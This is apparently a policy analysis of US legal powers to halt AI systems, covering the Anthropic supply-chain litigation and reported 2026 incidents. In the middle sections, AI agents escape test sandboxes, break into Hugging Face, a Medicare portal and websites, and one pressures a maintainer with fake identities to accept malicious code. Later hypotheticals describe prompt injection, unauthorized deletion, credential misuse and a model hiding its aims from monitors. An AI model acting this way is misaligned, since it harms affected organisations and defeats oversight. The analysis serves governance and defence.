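Several civilian agencies acted within days. On February 27 the General Services Administration, which buys products and services for other agencies, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude the next Tuesday, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. DHS leaders ordered firewall blocks across the department. Anthropic conceded, however, that it had no evidence that the Social Security Administration had acted.

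Some agencies decided to remove Claude before they knew what depended on it. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude and, on March 2, told employees to identify what relied on it and look for alternatives. The Kaspersky directive had given agencies 60 days for that work. Trade associations told the court that contractors had suspended partnerships and lacked clear guidance on products they had built using Claude. It is hard to say how much service the public lost, partly because the rush to remove Claude lasted only a month.

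On March 26 the California court suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation, but the section 4713 designation stayed in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the Defense Department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. Government lawyers, however, argued in the California case that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. It is unclear how far the department had gotten in removing Claude by September. In April the National Security Agency, part of the department, started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports that the California court cited.

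### Two courts reach different answers

On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. It also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The court read that definition to cover secret acts such as planting malicious code, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

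The department also made procedural mistakes. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the court found no sign that Hegseth had considered any. The department's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the designation, he told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

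The court also found that eight civilian agencies, including DHS and the Treasury, had acted unlawfully by carrying out Trump's directive, despite their argument that they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping". But it rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and it left the government free to stop buying Claude by lawful means. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

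Anthropic had to challenge the other designation separately, in the D.C. Circuit. In April three judges refused to suspend it. They said Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" and did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. On September 25 the same judges upheld the designation 2 to 1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Clearinghouse.

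The two rulings can both stand to some extent because they concern different statutes. But on largely the same facts, the California court found that the government had violated the Constitution, and the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had not. The D.C. Circuit's ruling carries more weight because it comes from an appeals court, though it does not bind courts in California.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the Defense Department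 can exclude Claude from purchases covered by section 4713, while the California ruling prevents agencies from enforcing Trump's wider ban.

### Exclusion and removal orders

The second designation relies on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 4713 lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but it can delay both for urgent national security reasons. Anthropic received the department's notice on March 4 but did not get the written determination until March 19, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026).

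The same law created a second process, in 41 U.S.C. 1323, that can cover many agencies at once. A council of officials from several agencies, led by OMB, can recommend exclusion orders, which bar agencies from buying a supplier's products, and removal orders, which require agencies to remove them from their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security issues these orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The supplier normally has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and can challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit.

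The government has seldom used either process. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, described section 4713 as "rarely used" before the Anthropic case. The first public order from the council's process appears to date from 2025 and covered only intelligence agencies.

Congress also specified that the 2018 law does not alter or impede any authority under section 3553. CISA could therefore order agencies to disconnect a dangerous AI product immediately while the council decided whether to exclude its supplier permanently.

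### Speed, fairness and legal risk

| Tool | How fast it works | When the supplier can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 17-01 | Removal started after 90 days | After the directive, before removal |
| Section 3252 designation | Purchases stopped at once, with 180 days for removal | Within 30 days afterward |
| Exclusion or removal order | Probably months | Before the order, normally |
| Emergency directive | Hours or days | No right to respond before the order |

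An emergency directive gives a supplier the least protection in advance, yet it may be one of the legally safer tools. The California court said that a company should normally get notice and a chance to respond before the government makes a final decision to take away a protected interest. It found such an interest because the designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. A directive to disconnect one product for two weeks would do less harm, since it would not ban the company from future contracts. The court also accepted that real urgency can justify acting first and hearing the company afterward, and an active attack would be a strong example of such urgency.

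A binding operational directive against a supplier is riskier when there is no emergency. The California court held that the government must meet its constitutional duties even when it follows a statute. By that reasoning, subsection (j) would not protect DHS from a due process claim. The D.C. Circuit ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai before finalizing its decision to label it a Chinese military company. DHS would be wise to hear from the supplier before removal begins, as it did in 2017.

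CISA could also lose the advantages of an emergency directive by using one carelessly. If it left an order in place for five years, as it did with SolarWinds, a temporary disconnection would start to look like a permanent ban. A court might also look for evidence that CISA had considered less intrusive alternatives. Writing down the technical reasons before announcing anything would help, as would keeping complaints about the company's politics out of the order.

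The September ruling suggests that some judges will defer heavily to the government on national security. CISA should not count on the same deference, because that case involved military purchases during a war and the full court may still reconsider it.

CISA could not have used an emergency directive to do what Trump and Hegseth did. A disagreement over contract terms is not in itself a threat to information security, and the military systems at the center of the dispute are largely outside CISA's authority. If officials distrust an AI supplier but have found no attack, a staged directive like the one for Kaspersky or the council's process would suit the problem better than an emergency directive. Both give agencies time to find out what depends on the model before they switch it off.

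## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the voluntary guidance that followed

The Defense Department's case against Anthropic came to depend on what a future version of Claude might do, but in the summer of 2026, AI agents did break into computers their operators never meant them to touch. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organizations or websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes.

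The US government responded with voluntary guidance. CISA does not appear to have issued any directive aimed at an AI system's own behavior.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In mid-July, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that it had detected and contained an AI agent inside its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well several of them could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such work. The models escaped an isolated test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

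OpenAI's security team found unusual activity on its network, while Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion on theirs. Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack when the two teams first spoke. OpenAI did not say in its July account when the intrusion began, so it is unclear how long the models were inside Hugging Face's network.

The models took test solutions from Hugging Face's main database, and OpenAI called the intrusion a "platform-level compromise". The models also entered four accounts on four other services, using one to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI said it had seen no broader effect on those services.

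Afterward OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. A government shutdown order would have a similar aim, but this model was easy to switch off. OpenAI had never intended to release it, so no customers depended on it.

### The UK AI Security Institute, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, started a routine hacking test on July 25. It gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but it permitted them to attack only a simulated network. On July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour, according to an August statement by OpenAI (2026).

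The hour doesn't include the time before detection, which could have lasted up to three days. AISI then took six days to tell OpenAI that one of its models was involved.

AISI identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. In the worst, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the change, according to AISI's account, quoted in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026). In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI named the model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and said that no harm had resulted.

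Nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the open internet, and AISI thought this might have contributed. Clearer instructions might not have been enough, because when AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often.

AISI also paused its riskiest hacking tests. It was ready to resume most of its testing about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. CISA handled SolarWinds similarly, but AISI was running the agents itself, so it didn't have to order anyone else to act.

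Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, reported on July 29 that it had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, and that a model had broken into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular paused the tests and has found no damage beyond that site's data.

### The Australian Medicare portal, June 2026

On June 18 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that delivers Medicare, 84 days later, on September 10. The government seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI and not from its own monitoring. It is unclear whether anyone stopped the agent or it finished what it was doing.

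Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations later that month. He also told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). The government may have caused some of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra.

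*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". OpenAI's review likewise found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. However, Hollingworth reported that the agent had potentially compromised three other government systems.

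### US government websites, September 2026

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and with Census Bureau data. It said the agents had accessed only public information, and it found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, entered accounts or changed any data (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

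Transluce, an independent AI research lab, reported more incidents the same day. It said agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office, and failed. Transluce also found activity aimed at other agencies, including the Justice and Commerce Departments, and at the websites of five states. It could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI, which said it was reviewing the findings. The Education Department checked its systems and found no evidence of impact.

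OpenAI found the activity during a review of its agents' behavior, and Transluce gave OpenAI further details from data on the open web. No agency seems to have reported the activity. It is unclear when it took place or whether anyone interrupted it.

These are all civilian federal agencies that CISA's directives cover. If the activity met the legal test of a substantial threat, CISA could have ordered every agency to search its logs for the same kind of traffic. But it could not have told agencies to disconnect the AI agents, because OpenAI was running them.

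The main reason to be careful with all four cases as precedents is that none involved an AI system that a US agency was using for its own work. They are better evidence on detection. Hugging Face and AISI themselves stopped the agents once they had noticed them, and AISI took only an hour. Australia found out after 12 weeks. If CISA learned of a similar breach that late, giving agencies one day rather than three to act would make little difference.

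### The 2025 plan for AI incidents

A year before the Hugging Face incident, the Trump administration promised to prepare for AI incidents. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for a mature federal capacity to respond to them. It asked NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to add AI to the standards and tools that incident response teams use. It also called for changes to CISA's playbooks for agencies, so that an agency's security chief would consult its chief AI officer during an incident. This is sensible because the person who knows how to disconnect a system may not know which services depend on it.

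NIST held a workshop on the subject on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. Its later report on the event covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin sent out on November 2. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the government now prefers for advanced AI, including today's systems.)

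Much of the basic work was still to come. NIST's areas for future work included updating its main guide to cybersecurity incident response and clarifying who does what when an incident involves a model's developer, the organization that deploys it and the people who use it. Officials issuing an emergency directive would need to know those roles in the first few hours, but 15 months after the plan the government was still working them out.

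### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

On May 1, 2026, CISA and the NSA published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organizations starting to use AI agents. CISA (2026) warned in its announcement that agents could gain more privileges than they should, behave unexpectedly and make it hard to tell who is accountable.

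The main advice is to avoid giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Organizations should also use several layers of defense, manage agents' identities carefully, monitor them continuously and think through possible attacks. These measures would make an emergency order easier to carry out, because an agency can disconnect an agent that has its own account and a short list of permissions much faster than one that shares staff passwords.

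Australia's cybersecurity agency helped write the guidance, but the guidance would not have prevented the Medicare breach seven weeks later. It is aimed at organizations that adopt agents, and the agent that breached Medicare belonged to an outside party.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The guidance that deals most directly with the summer's incidents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October. It covers both the security of testing environments and what to do when an agent gets out of control. Its main audience is organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The ten practices run from preparation to public reporting:

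1. Build technical controls. An agent should have only the access it needs, clear instructions on what is off limits, and a monitored gateway for any network traffic. The organization should be able to block or terminate it quickly.
2. Prepare the organization and its staff by setting criteria for how serious an incident is, running drills and giving outsiders a way to report what an agent has done.
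3. Monitor for unexpected activity.
4. Check that the monitoring works, and secure it.
5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence.
6. Limit the harm and shut down the unwanted activity.
7. Verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume.
8. Coordinate with the people and organizations affected.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share information publicly.

The document is most detailed on prevention. It advises developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in a test environment, which is reasonable given the summer's incidents. It also advises them to write rules in advance for responding to particular scenarios, and to automate the enforcement of those rules. That might have helped with the AISI test, where nobody seems to have noticed the agents' activity for up to three days.

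Practice 4 addresses a weakness in how developers monitor models during tests. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reported that the three agencies caution against relying on AI alone. They also want developers to work with independent outside auditors, and want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

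Practices 5 to 7 closely match CISA's order on SolarWinds, which required agencies to copy the evidence, disconnect the product and meet certain conditions before using it again. CISA could therefore adapt these three practices into an emergency directive on an AI agent, but it would have to add what the guidance lacks, including a named product, a deadline and a duty to report.

Practices 8 and 9 address delays in telling governments. A developer that followed them promptly would have told Australia about the Medicare breach in June or as soon as it found the problem. But OpenAI was already free to do that, and advice alone doesn't give a company a stronger reason to disclose an embarrassing failure quickly.

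The document is not written mainly for agencies that use AI agents in their daily work, although it says the practices "may also apply" to such organizations. NSA (2026) went further in its press release, saying that the agencies "strongly encourage" all organizations using these systems to adopt the practices, and that the practices are especially important for people who protect national security systems. The possible harms listed in the release include unapproved network activity, the removal of sensitive data and break-ins to other systems, all of which agents had done over the summer.

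### What binds anyone

| Measure | Whom it addresses | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Federal agencies | No, it sets policy but is not law |
| Guidance on adopting AI agents, May 2026 | Organizations that use agents | No |
| White House framework for testing models' hacking ability, August 2026 | AI developers | No |
| Ten practices, October 2026 | Developers and testers, and possibly users | No |
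| Rule on reporting cyber incidents, unfinished in November 2026 | Critical infrastructure companies | Not yet |

The White House finished its testing framework a few weeks after the intrusion at Hugging Face but left it voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Britain has also avoided compulsion for now. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and hopes to help industry agree on standards.

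The unfinished rule would implement a 2022 law by requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The rule missed its September target and was still awaiting White House review in November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Even when it takes effect, it may not help much with cases like the SEC one, where an agent behaves oddly but does no obvious damage.

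Civilian agencies would still be legally required to secure their systems and follow CISA's directives if their own AI agents went wrong. But CISA's 2026 emergency directives concern Cisco equipment, and its June patching rule concerns software flaws. Its guidance on faster containment, which Eddy (2026) describes in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, came out around the start of December in response to attackers' use of AI.

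During the summer's incidents there was no government AI system to disconnect, so a CISA directive would have accomplished little. The lack of a directive therefore doesn't show that CISA thinks it has no power to issue one. But it does leave agencies without a rehearsed procedure, and CISA would probably have to write its first directive of this kind during an emergency.

### Whether ordinary security controls are enough

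Former US officials warned in August that autonomous agents could unintentionally intrude on government systems, according to *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In September, OpenAI made its disclosure about the SEC and the Census Bureau. In October, AISI warned that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development.

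Some people in the AI industry warn of much greater dangers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, said humans could not "unplug" an advanced model once it was in use, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might take over "the entire internet" by building a network of hijacked machines.

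Several security experts disagreed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026). Matt Tait, a former specialist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, pointed out that the most capable models need extremely expensive machines that exist only in data centers. He saw "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves out and running elsewhere. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said Amodei's prediction was "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the network would survive or escape law enforcement. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, said companies could monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behavior, as they do with other security risks.

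The security experts have the better case so far on stopping an agent. OpenAI did not report that any model had copied itself during the Hugging Face intrusion, and AISI contained its agents by isolating a few machines. Tait's argument is weaker for smaller models that run on ordinary servers, and the October guidance tells developers to pay particular attention to channels through which a model could be copied. But someone can still turn off the computers running the large hosted models that agencies are most likely to use.

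Their case is weaker on prevention. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", but the models still escaped it. Some of the other failures had more ordinary causes. AISI had switched on internet access itself, and Irregular had misconfigured its environment. Experts told CyberScoop that the companies' test environments lacked technical controls and outside monitoring that security teams already know how to provide.

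Hartman acknowledged that such controls reduce capability and speed. In July, OpenAI accepted slower research in order to tighten controls on its infrastructure. Other developers don't have to do the same, and some experts who doubted the direst predictions also criticized the lack of federal oversight.

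## Whether AI misbehavior counts as an information security threat

None of the agents in the summer's incidents was doing a US agency's work, so CISA did not have to decide whether its emergency power covers a federal AI system that misbehaves. The answer depends largely on the word "unauthorized" in the statute. The power covers an agent that an attacker has hijacked, and it almost certainly doesn't cover a model that makes bad decisions with the agency's full approval. It is less clear whether the power covers an agent that destroys data or uses someone else's password with no attacker involved, but CISA could probably act in those cases.

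No court or agency appears to have ruled on these questions, so the legal readings below are analysis, not settled law.

### The legal definition of an incident

CISA can issue an emergency directive in response to a threat, a vulnerability or an incident. Section 3552 of the U.S. Code's Title 44 defines only "incident". It means an occurrence that does at least one of these things:

- It puts the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system in actual or imminent jeopardy, "without lawful authority".
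- It violates the law or an agency's security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies, or is about to.

The definition's clause on violations is very broad. An acceptable use policy sets out what people may do with an agency's computers, so an employee who streams films at work could cause an incident, and so could an AI agent that visits a forbidden website. The definition requires only an "occurrence" and doesn't mention who or what caused it, so it doesn't matter that a policy can't bind a program the way it binds a person.

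Agencies can influence what counts as an incident through their own rules. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), called for each agency to have a policy on the acceptable use of generative AI within 270 days, or by the end of that year. If an agency's policy forbids AI agents to delete files without a person's approval, any unapproved deletion is an incident.

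An incident justifies an emergency directive only if it poses a substantial threat to the agency's information security, which the law defines as protection from unauthorized access, destruction and similar harms. Most breaches of office rules, such as streaming films at work, don't pose such a threat.

The statute is better read as treating an AI system's action as "unauthorized" if it goes outside the assigned task, even when the system's account has technical permission to take it. Congress described integrity as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and an action can be improper even if the computer allowed it. If technical permission were enough, then the more carelessly an agency granted permissions, the less its AI system could do that counted as a security problem, which would be an odd result.

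The broad reading needs a limit, or every software bug would count as a security threat. The word "substantial" provides one, and it matters in most of the five hypothetical cases that follow.

### An agent hijacked through malicious input

If an AI agent sorts a benefits office's email, an attacker could send a message with hidden instructions to forward claimants' files to an outside address, and the agent might obey. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

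CISA has the power to act in this case, even though nobody broke in. The attacker had no right to the claimants' files, so the disclosure was unauthorized, although the agent used only the permissions the agency had given it. The agent also followed written instructions, as its developer had built it to do, but Log4j followed hidden instructions in much the same way, and CISA issued an emergency directive about it.

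Any real dispute would be about whether the threat was substantial. An agent that can read tax returns poses a serious danger, unlike one that can only read a public events calendar. CISA wouldn't have to wait for a theft before acting. If researchers showed that the same message worked on every copy of a product, that weakness would be a vulnerability.

### An agent that deletes records on its own

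An agency asks an AI agent to sort its case notes into folders, and the agent deletes several thousand that look like duplicates. Some of the deleted notes are AI-written summaries that caseworkers had relied on in their decisions.

Nobody asked for the deletion, so on the broad reading it was unauthorized. Staff can no longer use the notes, so the agency has lost availability as well as integrity. The deletion may also have broken the law. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* confirms that agencies may dispose of AI-related federal records only under a schedule approved by the Archives. It lists an agency's reliance on AI material in decision-making as one sign that the material is a federal record. Agencies can destroy some short-lived records once they no longer need them, but these summaries probably didn't qualify.

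On the other hand, the agency had given the AI agent permission to delete files, and a careless employee or a faulty script could have done the same damage. Congress created the emergency power after attackers stole personnel data, so using that power on what looks like an ordinary software error is a stretch.

CISA still has the better argument, because the statute requires neither an attacker nor bad intent. But CISA can act only while the danger lasts. If the affected agency has switched the agent off and restored the notes from a backup, there is no longer a substantial threat. There would still be one if 30 agencies used the same product and it could still delete files. Even then, the rule on the least intrusive means would probably favor removing the agent's permission to delete files over disconnecting it.

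### An agent that uses someone else's credentials

When no attacker is involved, the case for a directive is strongest if an AI agent gets past an access control. For example, an agent that prepares budget reports and has no access to the payroll database might find an administrator's password in an old file and use it to sign in.

The agency had set up the database to keep this agent out, so its access is unauthorized even on the narrow reading. The agent has probably broken the agency's password policy too. A less obvious harm is to integrity, which the statute defines to include "nonrepudiation", or being able to prove who did what. Once the agent has signed in as the administrator, its actions are logged as the administrator's.

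The definition of an incident does not mention outsiders, so the login could count as one even if the agent was the agency's own tool, was working for an employee, and exposed nothing to outsiders. The agency would have a stronger objection if the employee was entitled to see the payroll data anyway, since little confidential information would have leaked. But an agent that gets around one control may well get around others. If the same product did this at several agencies, CISA would have good grounds to call it a substantial threat. A single login that the agency caught and reversed would be a matter for its own security team.

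### A model that makes wrong or biased benefit decisions

The harm could be worst when a model is doing a task the agency authorized. For example, a model that decides disability claims could wrongly reject thousands of them, mostly from one ethnic group, and people could lose their income for months.

CISA could arguably act. Illegal discrimination may meet the definition of an incident because it is a violation of law. Each wrong decision also puts a wrong entry in the agency's database, which could count as an improper modification.

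The argument fails at the requirement of a substantial threat to information security. The agency authorized the model to read the files, make the decisions and record them. The records are intact and accurately show what the model decided. If integrity required every decision to be correct, CISA could issue an emergency directive over a clerk's arithmetic mistakes. The limits on a directive's purposes would also rule one out here, since an order to stop the model would protect claimants and not the agency's information.

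A model's bias would count as an information security threat if someone had caused it by tampering with the training data. Nobody may know this in the first hours, but CISA needs only reasonable suspicion, so evidence of tampering could justify a short-term order while investigators look into it. Biased decisions alone wouldn't be enough, because models often produce them without any tampering.

### A model suspected of hidden aims

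Researchers might suspect that a model used across the government follows its instructions only when it expects people to be watching, even though no agency has yet seen it do anything wrong.

A reasonably suspected threat or vulnerability is enough for CISA to issue an emergency directive, even without an incident. A model with hidden aims and access to an agency's files would be much like a back door. CISA has acted early before, when an attacker stole source code from F5, but it knew then that a theft had taken place.

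The main argument against issuing an emergency directive is that its trigger doesn't include a "risk", while the trigger for a binding operational directive does. A general worry about what a model might do is therefore probably not enough to justify an emergency directive.

Whether CISA can use its emergency power against AI misbehavior depends on the evidence. The power doesn't apply if the suspicion rests on a theory about advanced AI or on distrust of the supplier, as with the government's fear that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. If tests show that the version in use at agencies disables its monitoring or secretly copies data, CISA has a suspected vulnerability in a named product and could probably act. Many real cases would fall between these, with worrying test results that nobody can fully explain. A binding operational directive would then be legally safer than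 an emergency directive, as it was for Kaspersky.

### How CISA and NIST define an AI incident

CISA and NIST have each used working definitions of an AI incident. The definitions have no legal force, but they influence what agencies prepare for and report.

In 2024, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with private companies, held a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 experts responded to a simulated attack on a system that used AI. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* quotes the definition of an AI incident. The incident had to jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, of another system it enabled or created, or of information stored on either. It also had to be "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior" and require someone to intervene. That last condition makes the definition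 narrower than the statute's. It is unclear whether a hijacked agent quietly copying files while doing its normal work would count as disruption.

CISA wrote in *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* that two exercises aimed to capture information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents". But the definition for the first exercise covered only the usual security harms, so it would exclude biased benefit decisions.

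NIST went further at its workshop in May 2026, where Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI under attack | An adversary compromises the security of an AI system | Prompt injection, model theft, poisoned training data |
| Misuse or malfunction | An AI system's use or failure causes harm in some other way | Help with making a bioweapon, invented facts, reward hacking (scoring well on a task in a way nobody intended) |

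For attacks, Raunak and Cihon quoted a definition from a playbook by the CISA partnership that ran the 2024 exercise. This version includes the statute's phrase "without lawful authority" and has no condition about disruption. The hijacked email agent counts as an attack, and the biased benefits model counts as a malfunction.

NIST plans separate guidance for attacks and for malfunctions, and the agents that deleted notes and used the administrator's password don't fit neatly into either category. Both jeopardized information without lawful authority, which meets the working definition of an attack, but there was no adversary. An agency might therefore treat the password case as a malfunction and never report it to CISA as a security incident. NIST could prevent this by stating that a malfunction can also be a security incident.

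In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) gave the workshop a broader definition from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. It covers any event in which unexpected or undesirable behavior by an AI system causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, whether or not anyone intended it. In-Q-Tel studied 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. The data predate today's AI agents, and companies may keep attacks out of the news, so today's share could be quite different. Even so, a response plan that covered only attacks would probably miss many failures.

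### Stopping an AI system without an emergency directive

If CISA can't issue an emergency directive, the government still has several ways to stop an AI system. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Who acts | When they can act | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| The agency using the system | For any lawful reason | Minutes to hours after it decides |
| The agency, under OMB's AI rules | When high-impact AI fails minimum practices | Days to months, as the rules set no deadline |
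| CISA, with a binding operational directive | When it suspects a security risk | Days to issue, then days to months to carry out |
| The president | For any lawful reason | Hours to give the order, days for agencies to act |

An agency's own decision is the fastest option, and the most natural one for the biased benefits model. The agency head is already responsible for the system and doesn't need CISA's permission to turn it off. A new General Services Administration (GSA) clause for contracts to buy large language models addresses a possible objection from suppliers that their contracts don't allow a sudden suspension. It lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An earlier draft allowed a suspension only until the supplier had fixed performance problems.

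GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers chatbots, AI agents and similar products that handle government data, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts but don't have to, so some older contracts may lack it.

Under the same clause, a supplier has seven days to tell the government about a change that makes a model materially more biased, less accurate or less well guarded. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. An agent could do a lot in an afternoon, well before either deadline. The government may also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, which could reveal a problem sooner.

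The harder part is noticing that something is wrong. An Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a person "in the AI loop" "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Brennen told the workshop that finding the cause can also take weeks. She recommended that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it, so that staff know what to do with the system while they look for the cause.

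### OMB's rule on high-impact AI

OMB's rules come closest to filling the gap left by the emergency power. OMB Director Russell Vought's memo, M-25-21, replaced a Biden administration memo in April 2025. FAS, a science policy group, describes the new memo's approach as more flexible and agency-driven. M-25-21 was still the governing policy in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies on how to apply it to hiring.

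The memo defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. It also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on who can receive or keep federal benefits. For these systems, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before using it.
2. Assess its likely impact.
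3. Monitor it for harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to document that they were doing this. If a use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This wording allows an agency to turn off the AI in a claims system, for example, and keep the rest of the system running.

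This rule would cover the biased benefits model, but Vought set no deadline for switching anything off. The rule also depends mainly on whether the agency followed the seven practices, not on how much harm the system did. An agency that had followed all of them could first try to fix the model, and would have to stop using it only if it couldn't reduce the risk properly.

Agencies can avoid the rule in other ways. Small, temporary pilot programs are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a required practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. In both cases, the officer works for the agency that wants to use the AI.

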